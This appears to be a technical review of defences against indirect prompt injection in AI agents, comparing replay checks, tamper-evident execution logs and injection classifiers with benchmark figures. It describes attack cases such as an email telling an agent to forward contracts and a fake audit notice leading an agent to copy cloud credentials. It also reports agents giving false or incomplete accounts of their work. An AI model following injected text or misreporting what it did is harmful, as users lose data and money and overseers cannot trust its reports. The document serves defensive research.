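| Score of the email | 40 ÷ 20 = 2.0 | 22 ÷ 20 = 1.1 |
| Result with τ = 0 | flags the email | lets the call run |

The email has a high score even for the honest payment because, without it, the model would have to guess the account number. Guessing eight digits at random would by itself lower log P by ln 10⁸ ≈ 18.4. The payment goes through only because the request has an even higher score. With τ = 0.5, CausalArmor would flag the email here too.

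When CausalArmor flags an output, another language model removes the instructions from it, using the user's request and the proposed tool as a guide to which facts to keep. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the output, then asks the agent for a new call instead of simply blocking the original one. When Kim and colleagues left the old reasoning in place, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, because the agent could pick up the injected goal again from that reasoning.

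They also prove a limit on the probability of a successful attack:

Pr(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M the number of possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the flagged text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is 50 × e⁻⁸ ≈ 1.7%. But the proof assumes that γ is positive, which amounts to assuming that the cleaning worked.

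Removing one text at a time can also miss an attack. If two emails contain the same instruction, the model can still follow one after CausalArmor removes the other, so neither may get a high score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several texts, but they think this would be hard to do in ordinary language. They suggest scoring groups of texts together in future.

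### AgentSentry's four replays

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, change the request and the tool output separately. In two of the replays, a fixed prompt called the probe replaces the user's request. It asks whether the tool output tries to direct the agent and, if so, which exact words do this and what call they would lead to. Ordinary code then deletes those words to make a cleaned output. The four conditions are:

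| | Original output | Cleaned output |
|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | p(user, original) | p(user, cleaned) |
| **Probe** | p(probe, original) | p(probe, cleaned) |

Each p is the share of replays under that condition that propose a particular call. Let a be the call the agent is about to make and m the call that the probe found. AgentSentry calculates four differences:

- S_U = p(user, original) − p(probe, original), for call a. This measures whether the call depends on the user's request while the email is intact.
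- S_M = p(probe, original) − p(probe, cleaned), for call m. This measures whether the deleted words account for the call that the probe found.
- S_R = p(user, cleaned) − p(probe, cleaned), for call a. This measures whether the call depends on the user's request once the deleted words are gone.
- S_L = p(user, original) − p(user, cleaned), for call a. This measures whether the call disappears when the words go but the request stays.

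AgentSentry runs each condition once, so every p is 0 or 1. In case A, the agent first proposes the payment and then the forwarding. If the probe finds the instruction to forward the contracts, the differences should come out like this:

| Pending call | S_U | S_M | S_R | S_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Marta | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward the contracts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The main rule raises an alarm when both S_L and S_M are above zero. It therefore flags the forwarding but not the payment, although both calls follow the same email. Two more rules are meant to detect attacks that develop slowly. One tracks the trends in S_U and S_M over three tool outputs, and the other checks whether the pending call matches one the probe recently found.

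After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned email. In a test with Qwen3-Max on 560 attacked office tasks, the agent completed 92.3% of the tasks when it continued and 55.4% when it stopped at the alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

### When the email supplies a value

Even the legitimate payment depends on Marta's email. *APEX* (2026) gives the similar example of a web page summary, which has to depend on the page.

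What a replay check needs to know is whether the email only supplied a value for the user's task or gave the agent a new goal. The four methods approach this differently:

- MELON relies on the fact that a value by itself gives the agent nothing to do. With the user's request hidden, a bare account number shouldn't lead to a payment.
- AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the account number but weakens any instruction to use it.
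- CausalArmor's score doesn't separate the two, since it measures all influence together. The model that cleans the flagged output has to tell them apart.
- AgentSentry's probe looks for words that try to direct the agent, and the software leaves other facts in place.

The distinction is harder to draw when the user hands over part of the decision. In an example from He et al., a user asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English, and Bob otherwise. The page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but text on the page may not add Carol as a recipient. If the user instead asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the goals also come from the list. He et al. exclude such cases from AttriGuard's scope when an attacker can edit the list, because the user has then asked for any task the attacker adds.

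The invoice raises the same problem. A legitimate invoice may contain the sentence "Please pay 400 euros into this account". With the user's request hidden, that sentence could lead the model to propose the payment, and MELON would raise a false alarm. If the invoice only lists the amount and account, MELON should raise no alarm, but it would also raise none in case B.

The other methods fail on Case B for the same reason. AttriGuard's rewritten email still contains the attacker's account number, so the agent proposes the same payment in the replay and AttriGuard allows the call. CausalArmor would give the true and false numbers similar scores. AgentSentry's probe finds no instruction to delete, so the cleaned email is identical to the original. Only a check against a trusted record, such as the supplier register, can distinguish the two numbers.

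Zhang and colleagues found this weakness when they designed attacks against AgentSentry's mechanisms. Of 36 attacks, 19 worked on an agent without a defence, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The two that got through presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry stopped three similar attacks because the false recipient came with wording that told the agent what to do. An attacker who changes the account number without comment therefore has a better chance than one who adds "use these new bank details instead".

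APEX can catch misused values without a replay. Before the agent reads any outside text, APEX works out from the user's request where each argument may come from. It then replaces identifying values that the task doesn't need, such as account numbers in unrelated emails, with random tokens. If one of these tokens appears in a proposed call, the agent took the value from a source that the task didn't allow. But APEX never replaces a value that the task needs, so it wouldn't replace the account number in Marta's email, even if an attacker had altered it.

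### Attacks stopped and work lost

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four standard attacks. Attack success fell to or near zero in every setting. With Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 54.4% of ordinary tasks under AttriGuard and 59.8% without a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 67.4% and 57.6%. The researchers had removed 62 of the 944 attacked cases because they fell outside AttriGuard's scope, including those in which the user had delegated the decision to untrusted text. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks like case B.

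In the same study, an average of 0.26% of attacks succeeded against MELON with Gemini but 10.46% with Llama, so the method seems to depend heavily on how a model behaves when its task is missing.

Kim and colleagues report that CausalArmor brought attack success on AgentDojo close to zero with little reduction in ordinary tasks completed. They also tested it on DoomArena, where a second language model acts as the attacker. This model reads the conversation between a customer and a shop's agent and rewrites the product catalogue in response. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

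AgentSentry's developers compared all four methods on a larger version of AgentDojo. These are their figures for GPT-4o, with the columns for attacked runs averaged over three types of attack:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.35% | 50.40% | 26.17% | 0% |
| MELON | 56.70% | 30.25% | 0.95% | 23.71% |
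| AttriGuard | 73.20% | 72.29% | 4.15% | 25.77% |
| CausalArmor | 71.13% | 55.92% | 12.23% | 57.73% |
| AgentSentry | 76.29% | 74.13% | 0% | 2.06% |

The table doesn't establish a ranking, because AttriGuard and CausalArmor did much worse here than in their developers' own tests. FIDES also did much worse than in its developers' tests when researchers with a competing system ran it. No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 attacked cases with each of three models, but for each model the true success rate of attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.39%. Attacks designed specifically against AgentSentry could succeed more often.

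AgentSentry also did less well on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues built 96 attacks in which the injected text came 3 to 24 steps before the harmful action, sat in the agent's stored memory or was split across several sources. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 matching tasks that contained no attack.

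The most demanding test of AttriGuard and MELON used an attacker who knew the defence and could see which calls it blocked. A search program rewrote the injected text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. With Gemini, 82.0% of the attacks on MELON succeeded, although none had succeeded with the standard texts. Against AttriGuard, with all three kinds of rewriting switched on, 6.6% succeeded with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts with Gemini increased the success rate against MELON to 90.2% but did not change the rate against AttriGuard.

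Some of the generated attacks told AttriGuard's rewriting model to leave the text alone, and these failed. All the successful ones got the agent to visit a particular website by mentioning that the site had more information. Visiting it was a plausible step in the user's task, so the agent still did so in the replay, even with no command in the text. With only 61 cases and one successful goal, the test can't show how AttriGuard would perform against a wider range of goals, but it is good evidence that AttriGuard is harder to defeat than MELON.

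### The cost of a replay and the chance of error

Replays make the agent slower. When He and colleagues tested Gemini under attack, the average task took 11.5 seconds without a defence, 16.6 with MELON and 32.4 with AttriGuard. AgentSentry increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-Max from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds, and the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0. CausalArmor added only 38% to the time for ordinary DoomArena tasks, because it checks just the privileged actions and can score all its altered conversations in one batch.

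A single replay can also give the wrong answer by chance. Language models normally choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same input can lead to different calls. Even with this randomness at its minimum, He and colleagues saw occasional differences between runs, mainly because providers may send requests to different versions of a model or to different hardware.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If AttriGuard wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate calls, a task with 18 calls has a 1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 30% chance of at least one false block. This may partly explain why Llama's score on AgentDojo's travel tasks, some of which need as many as 18 calls, fell by about 20 percentage points with AttriGuard.

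Developers could repeat each replay and go with the majority. Suppose each replay gives the wrong answer with probability e, and the errors are independent. For an odd number of replays n, the majority is wrong with probability

E(n) = Σ C(n, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replays out of n. For three replays this is 3e²(1 − e) + e³.

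| Replays | Majority wrong if e = 10% | Majority wrong if e = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 68.3% |

With e = 2%, three replays per call would reduce the chance of a false block over 18 calls from about 30% to about 2%. The agent would need three extra model calls at every step instead of one, besides any rewriting.

A stricter rule could require a call to survive every replay, for example all three of three independent replays. If an injected call survives each replay 10% of the time, only 0.1% of injected calls would pass. But if a legitimate call fails each replay 10% of the time, the rule would block 27.1% of legitimate calls.

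These calculations are valid only if the errors are independent, and an attacker can make them correlated. Every replay uses the same email and usually the same model, so wording that misleads the model once is likely to do so again. If the wording works more than half the time, adding replays makes the majority vote less reliable, as the column for 60% shows. In case B, the attacker's account number stays in the email in every AttriGuard replay, so e is close to 1 and repeating the test doesn't help.

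## Records of what the agent did, kept by an outside observer

When a run ends, the user usually reads only the agent's final message. In case A, that message might be "I've paid Marta's invoice", which would be true but leave out the contracts. An execution record, which the agent can't write or edit, lets the user or an investigator check that message.

### The agent's own report

A model writes its report after reading the attacker's text, so the text can influence the report as well as the tool calls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents based on 13 models. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also kept it hidden. In one example, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions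 for the agent to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Real attackers would probably do worse, because the contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger.

Reports can also be wrong when nobody attacks the agent. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions. In 162 of them (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every database command because each began with a comment, and the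 user got the same errors.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents mention about one in eleven of their actions in their reports, so a user has no reason to be suspicious when a report omits something.

The agent may also not know what happened, because writing a call doesn't guarantee that it has the intended effect. Yang, Li and colleagues had 13 models save a change to a program, along with a message that contained quotation marks. All the models wrote a correct command, but other software altered it on the way, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent claimed success anyway.

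### HANSARD's five observers

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues for investigating harm done by groups of agents, assumes that the agents may try to mislead the investigator. It places observers at five points:

- calls to a model
- tool calls, such as the payment to Marta
- messages between agents
- writes to an agent's memory
- delegation, when one agent gives a task to another.

The observers aren't agents, and the text they record can't instruct them. Each observer keeps its signing key in a protected part of the computer that the agents can't reach. For every event, the observer signs an entry containing the next sequence number and a link to the previous entry. If entry 12 arrives right after entry 10, entry 11 is missing, and the software can raise an alarm at once.

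The observers also label each piece of text by its source. If an agent saves a conclusion drawn from untrusted text, such as a new account number for Marta, and no observer has recorded a check on it, HANSARD flags the write. The record also includes an agent's explanation of its own reasoning, but HANSARD doesn't treat it as evidence of what caused an action.

Before the agents start work, the company signs a list of the channels that the observers cover and the channels it knows they don't cover. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that the company never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

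HANSARD also limits what an investigator may conclude. A complete record from one observer supports only a description of events. A claim about causes also requires replays. Naming a responsible company further requires independent observers in other organisations, because someone who controls a company's logging can omit or invent entries. Sardianos and colleagues say that no design can defeat this from inside the company, but records kept elsewhere, such as the bank's, can reveal the inconsistency.

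Replays that remove one agent at a time can miss a cause, just as CausalArmor can miss an instruction that appears in two emails. Suppose two agents would each forward the contracts if the other didn't. Neither then seems responsible. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when the investigator removes the agents in S from the replay. HANSARD calculates

ρ = [v(all agents) − Σ v(each agent alone)] / v(all agents).

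Here ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1, which shows that the harm came from the combination. If both agents had been necessary, ρ would be (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on real cases.

### A chain of five entries

A hash is another name for a digest, like the one that ties an approval to an exact call. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

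Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so finding a different entry with the same value is practically impossible. The table uses a toy function that is easy to check by hand. Each entry has a made-up code eᵢ, and its value hᵢ is the last two digits of 7 × hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, starting from h₀ = 0. The attacker in case A wants to hide entry 4.

| No. | Entry | Code | Original hash | Entry 4 altered (code 77) | Entry 4 deleted |
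|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open Marta's email | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | pay the invoice | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | open the contracts | 40 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | send the contracts to an outside address | 32 | 10 | 55 | |
| 5 | mark Marta's email as read | 58 | 28 | 43 | 36 |

If the attacker changes the recipient in entry 4 and nothing else, the entry no longer matches its stored hash of 10. If he also recalculates the later hashes, the chain ends in 43, but the observer has already published 28. He would also need the observer's key to sign the new entries. Deleting entry 4 makes the entry numbers jump from 3 to 5 and changes the last hash to 36.

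Deleting entry 5 is harder to notice, because the first four entries still form a valid chain. Only someone who has the published hash, 28, can tell that the last entry is missing. HANSARD's observers therefore publish their hashes continuously.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and invented entries. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Sequence numbers help only if an independent observer assigns them as events happen. If the contracts leave by a route that no observer covers, that event gets no number, and the sequence shows no gap.

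### The command sent and the command received

An observer may record a tool call correctly and still be wrong about what the computer did. Yang, Li and colleagues followed shell commands through five handovers, or hops. The agent's software packages the command, a wrapper passes it to the shell, the shell interprets it, the operating system hands the arguments to a program, and the program reads them.

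The researchers put a probe in place of the program that would have run the command, to see what arrived at a hop. For the Bash shell, the probe was a start-up file that Bash reads before running a command, so it received the command after the wrapper had handled it. They then used the receiving program's own parser to compare the command before and after the wrapper, because differently written commands can mean the same thing.

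They replayed 47,828 shell calls that coding agents had made for six developers at one company, all on Windows. Of these, 11,982 had features that made a change possible, such as backslashes, quotation marks or long text, and 1,199 of those (10.0%) changed on the way. The 12.0% for Claude Code's Bash tool was 902 of 7,491 such calls, and those 902 were about 2.8% of the tool's 32,259 calls overall. Of 663 calls that ran after the wrapper had merged pairs of backslashes, 535 did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

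The rate depends on the setup. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 calls with such features changed. On Linux, all 161,214 calls in a separate set arrived as written, because the agent's software passed each command directly to the shell. The 10% therefore isn't a general error rate for agents, but it shows why a record should state where its observer was placed. An entry made before the wrapper is evidence of what the model requested, and only an observer further along can show what the program received.

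### Making the action wait for the record

Most execution records help people detect an attack and find its source after it happens. A record can prevent an action only if the action cannot run until the record is made.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a design that can work this way. They define a run as x = (C, T, R):

- C is a contract that states who the agent acts for, what it may do, and for how long.
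- T is a signed history of events. Each event that changes something refers to the approval for it and contains a hash of the change.
- R is the replay context, which includes the software versions, random seeds and tool outputs needed to reconstruct the run.

A validator accepts the record if it is well formed and meets five conditions:

1. The run begins with a valid approval under a contract that nobody has revoked.
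2. Every change has an earlier approval that covers it.
3. No change follows from a refused call.
4. The hashes, signatures and order of events are intact.
5. The stored inputs and versions match the hashes in the history.

Only one component, the effector, holds the credentials to change anything. Before each change, it must send an event to the recorder and receive a signed acknowledgement. If the recorder fails, Marta's payment doesn't run. *CATP* (2026), a design for local authorisation records, also forbids an action if the software can't save its record.

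Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the chance that the validator accepts a record of a run that broke the rules:

Pr(accepted despite a violation) ≤ ε_crypto + ε_trace + ε_dep + ε_clock

The terms are the chances that an attacker breaks the cryptography, that a change bypasses the recorder, that the run used an input nobody declared, and that the recorder's clock fails. If these are 0%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0%, they add up to a limit of 0.7%. Better signatures wouldn't reduce this limit, because a leaked password for the payment system would raise ε_trace however strong the cryptography was.

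The software can also hold the next step until the validator has accepted the record so far. In case A, this would stop the agent from sending the contracts if the approval were missing. But if the contract the validator checks against allowed emails to any address, the record would be valid and the agent would send them. HANSARD can also hold an action until a person signs it, but only after it raises an alarm.

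A record made before a payment runs doesn't show whether the bank completed it. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives the call signs a receipt for what it observed. The bank's receipt would contain the account number that reached the bank, even if the agent's software had falsified its log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the software that runs the tools signs each result with a key the model can't reach. If the model claims a search it never ran, it can't produce a valid receipt for it. Unlike Figuera's design, this version doesn't protect against an attacker who controls that software, but Figuera's design requires banks and mail services to adopt it.

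### Prototypes and proposals

HANSARD has not been built. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system", and nobody knows whether a busy company could afford to run its five observers and repeated replays.

Rhodes and Kang's prototype, built on one machine, increased the time for a single action from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds and the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions by 4.4%. The validator rejected every record in which they had bypassed the approval step or replaced, reordered or deleted events, and accepted every untouched record. They point out that these results follow from the design. They didn't test against an attacker with a stolen signing key.

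In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) built a system that seals the record of a whole run. It detected all three kinds of tampering he tried and captured every expected model call and every expected call through a standard tool connection. But across ten test scenarios, it captured on average only 65.2% of the types of evidence each should have produced. He also notes that anyone with the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect. Figuera measured only the speed of the cryptographic operations.

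The *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the internet standards body, and was valid only until 11 October 2026. It names a reference implementation but contains no measurements. After a run ends, the software computes one hash, called the witness root, over all the files that describe the run. Each call has its own hash, but that hash doesn't include the previous call's hash, so the calls aren't linked as in the table above. Anyone who controls the files can alter them until the software publishes the root. The draft also requires a replay to produce the same root, but the root covers the run's start and finish times, so a replay would have to copy those times from the original.

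### A correct record of the wrong payment

Sergeev and Ikher (2026), in *The Witnessed Execution Protocol (WEXP)*, another Internet-Draft, distinguish four claims that a record might support. For Marta's invoice, they would be:

- **Observation:** someone recorded or reported an event concerning the payment.
- **Intent:** someone planned or approved this exact payment.
- **Invocation:** the call reached the payment tool.
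- **Execution:** the tool carried out the payment.

Even good evidence that an agent executed a payment doesn't show that the payment was correct, that it had a lasting effect, or that whoever approved it had the authority to do so.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly notes that existing logs, such as a tool history, can show that the agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient. Keeping every detail wouldn't solve this, and it would give developers and auditors access to private messages and passwords they don't need.

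In case B, the record would differ from that of the honest payment only in the account number. If Marta later asks why she hasn't received her money, the firm can use the record to trace the false number to the email and look for other payments to that account.

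## Classifiers: judging the text instead of tracking its origin

A classifier usually checks Marta's email when it arrives, whereas execution records mostly help after the money is gone. Classifiers are the easiest of these defences to add to an existing agent, but their published scores are a poor guide to how they will perform in that agent.

### From labelled examples to a blocked email

Developers train an injection classifier, often a small language model, on texts already marked as attacks or as harmless. For each text x, the classifier computes a score s(x) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to reduce the total loss

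L = −Σ [yᵢ log s(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − s(xᵢ))],

where yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless text. An attack that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training pushes the scores of known attacks up. In use, the software flags a text if s(x) ≥ θ. As with PROVISO, the choice of threshold θ trades missed attacks against false alarms.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same model five times from different random starting points and each time chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a classifier's score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack.

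Instead of training a classifier, a developer can also ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection, as PromptArmor does. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that read tool outputs, the agent's whole context or its proposed tool calls. A model that decides whether the user wanted a proposed call, as SARA's does, is checking authorisation.

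Systems respond to alarms differently. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup with Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, which scores each new tool output separately. If the score crosses the threshold, the software replaces the whole output with a notice that the data was omitted. Other systems stop the task and ask a person, or delete content from the model's working state.

Replacing Marta's whole email in case A would remove the instruction to forward the contracts, but it would also remove the invoice, so the agent couldn't pay it. A sanitiser rewrites the email or deletes only the suspect passages. If it works, the agent receives the invoice without the instruction. Sanitising is harder than detection because the sanitiser has to find where the attack begins and ends, and a mistake could remove the amount or the account number.

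### The same sentence from two senders

If the user types "Forward the signed contracts to our outside lawyer," the agent should do it. If the same sentence appears in Marta's email, it may be the attack in case A. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give it the same score both times. Information-flow control labels it trusted when it comes from the user and untrusted when it comes from the email. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that injected text is often harmless in itself and becomes an attack only when it conflicts with the original instructions.

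An attacker can also word the injection as routine business. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to remove insecure cryptography from a program. The output of its first command contained a notice that a security audit had blocked the work until someone verified the project's cloud credentials. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, read the credentials, copied them into another file and then went back to its task.

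Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, measured how much an attack's wording affects detection by a tool he develops. Its rules for matching known phrases caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones. Another of his detectors, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, had a perfect score on synthetic test data but caught none of 30 reworded attacks in generated business documents. When it was combined with two other detectors, the three together caught 22.

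Case B gives a classifier even less evidence of an attack, since the attacker only has to change some digits. The classifier would probably let both the true and the false account number through, whereas a label would restrict both.

Some classifiers also take the source of the text or the user's request as input. Their output is still an estimate, and the extra information doesn't always improve it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave the user's request to a detector called Sheltron, and its false alarms on one benchmark rose from 4.4% to 69.7% of harmless outputs. Sheltron accepts such an input, but its documentation doesn't describe this use.

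### 100,000 tool outputs, ten of them hostile

Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool outputs, of which 10 contain an attack. The classifier detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. On average, it produces these results:

| | Outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 999.9 | 98,990.1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,009.4 | 98,990.6 |

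Only 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.94% of the alarms are real, or about one in 106. In general, if π is the share of outputs that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even if the classifier caught all ten attacks, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real at a 95% detection rate, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 10,500 harmless outputs.

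Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that people in the field still have no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

If staff review the alarms, they will soon expect every one to be false. If the software blocks flagged outputs automatically, false alarms will disrupt ordinary tasks. A task with ten harmless outputs has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The figure of ten attacks is invented, and a company under sustained attack would see a larger share of real alarms.

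### Detectors work best on text like their training data

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text they would screen inside an agent. To collect outputs known to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench without a language model. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and counted an output as injected if it had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

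The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three use a threshold that limits false alarms to 1% on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
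| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's message that it had updated a password. False alarms like this probably explain why the agent with PIGuard left so many clean tasks unfinished in Yan and colleagues' comparison.

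PIGuard had the best BIPIA scores but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false alarm rate. Liu found that its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack texts planted in τ-bench, though the τ-bench texts appeared only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench attacks whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the short prompts did not help it detect the same text inside a tool's output. Horizon-Labs' training data had the form of agent inputs, and Liu found no overlap between it and the benchmarks.

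False alarm rates carried over better. A detector that often flagged harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. A company can therefore learn a good deal by running a detector on its own agent's ordinary outputs, without any attacks. It would need many outputs, though. Horizon-Labs raised no alarm on 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but its true false alarm rate could still be about 1%, the rate in the example above. On τ-bench it flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs.

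The detection figures are also optimistic. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, whereas a company would have to set it in advance. The attacks were fixed texts that were not adapted to evade the detector.

Shire and Kim found a similar weakness in detectors they had trained themselves. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on test data like its training data, but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics that they chose from public collections. Adding harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar constructed texts, but left many on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the one-third rate isn't an estimate for everyday use.

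### Guard models in a terminal

INFUSE tests agents that type commands into a terminal. To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Two of the defences were Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, models built to judge the safety of chat messages. Each guard read every piece of untrusted text and classified whether it contained an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour. If the guard flagged the text, the software replaced it with a placeholder.

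| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Rewriting each text as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Markers around each text that show its source | 25.7% |
| Repeated instructions to follow only the user's request | 14.3% |

The guards did much worse than a few lines of instructions to the agent. But the guards are general safety models, so their results are weak evidence about detectors trained on agent inputs. The rewriting defence is a simple sanitiser, and with two of the five models it slightly increased the number of successful attacks. The repeated instructions raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points with one model but lowered it by 16.9 with another.

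The comparison is approximate. For four of the models, the last three defences ran on only seven of the tasks. The main scorer was a language model, and it missed 24 of 60 successful attacks in a sample that people also checked.

Nguyen and colleagues separately tested a simplified control based on CaMeL, which derived a policy from the user's request and checked every command against it. It made no measurable difference. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, attack success was 46.5% without it and 43.0% with it. This is weak evidence against CaMeL, both because the control was simplified and because the scorer looked at what the agent decided as well as what it did, so it may have counted attempts that the control stopped. The result does show how hard it is to add such a policy to an agent whose only tool can run any command. SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection, did better, cutting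 attack success on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.6% to 7.8%.

### A sanitiser that stopped the standard attacks

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two "firewalls" between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer is a language model that receives the user's request and a tool output, then writes the output out again without any suspected injection. The Minimizer removes private data that the task doesn't need from the arguments of outgoing calls. They compared both with an ordinary detector on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o:

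| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| Detector | 41.49% | 21.14% | 7.95% |
| Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0% |
| Sanitizer and Minimizer | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0% |

On τ-bench, the detector and the Sanitizer both stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks with the detector, compared with 59.1% with the Sanitizer and 51.7% without a defence. The agent evidently completes far more tasks when the defence keeps the harmless part of an output.

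Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on four benchmarks in their paper's summary, but 16.3% of attacks on Agent Security Bench (ASB) still succeeded. They attribute this to ASB's scoring, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless.

They also found faults that make these benchmarks less reliable. ASB adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent chose them. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the items and amounts in a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't finish. Some of its scoring rules also fail an agent that did the task but sent an extra message. Correcting these faults raised an undefended agent's completion rate under attack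 from 60.9% to 72.2%. AgentDojo may therefore understate how well agents complete tasks under attack, with or without defences.

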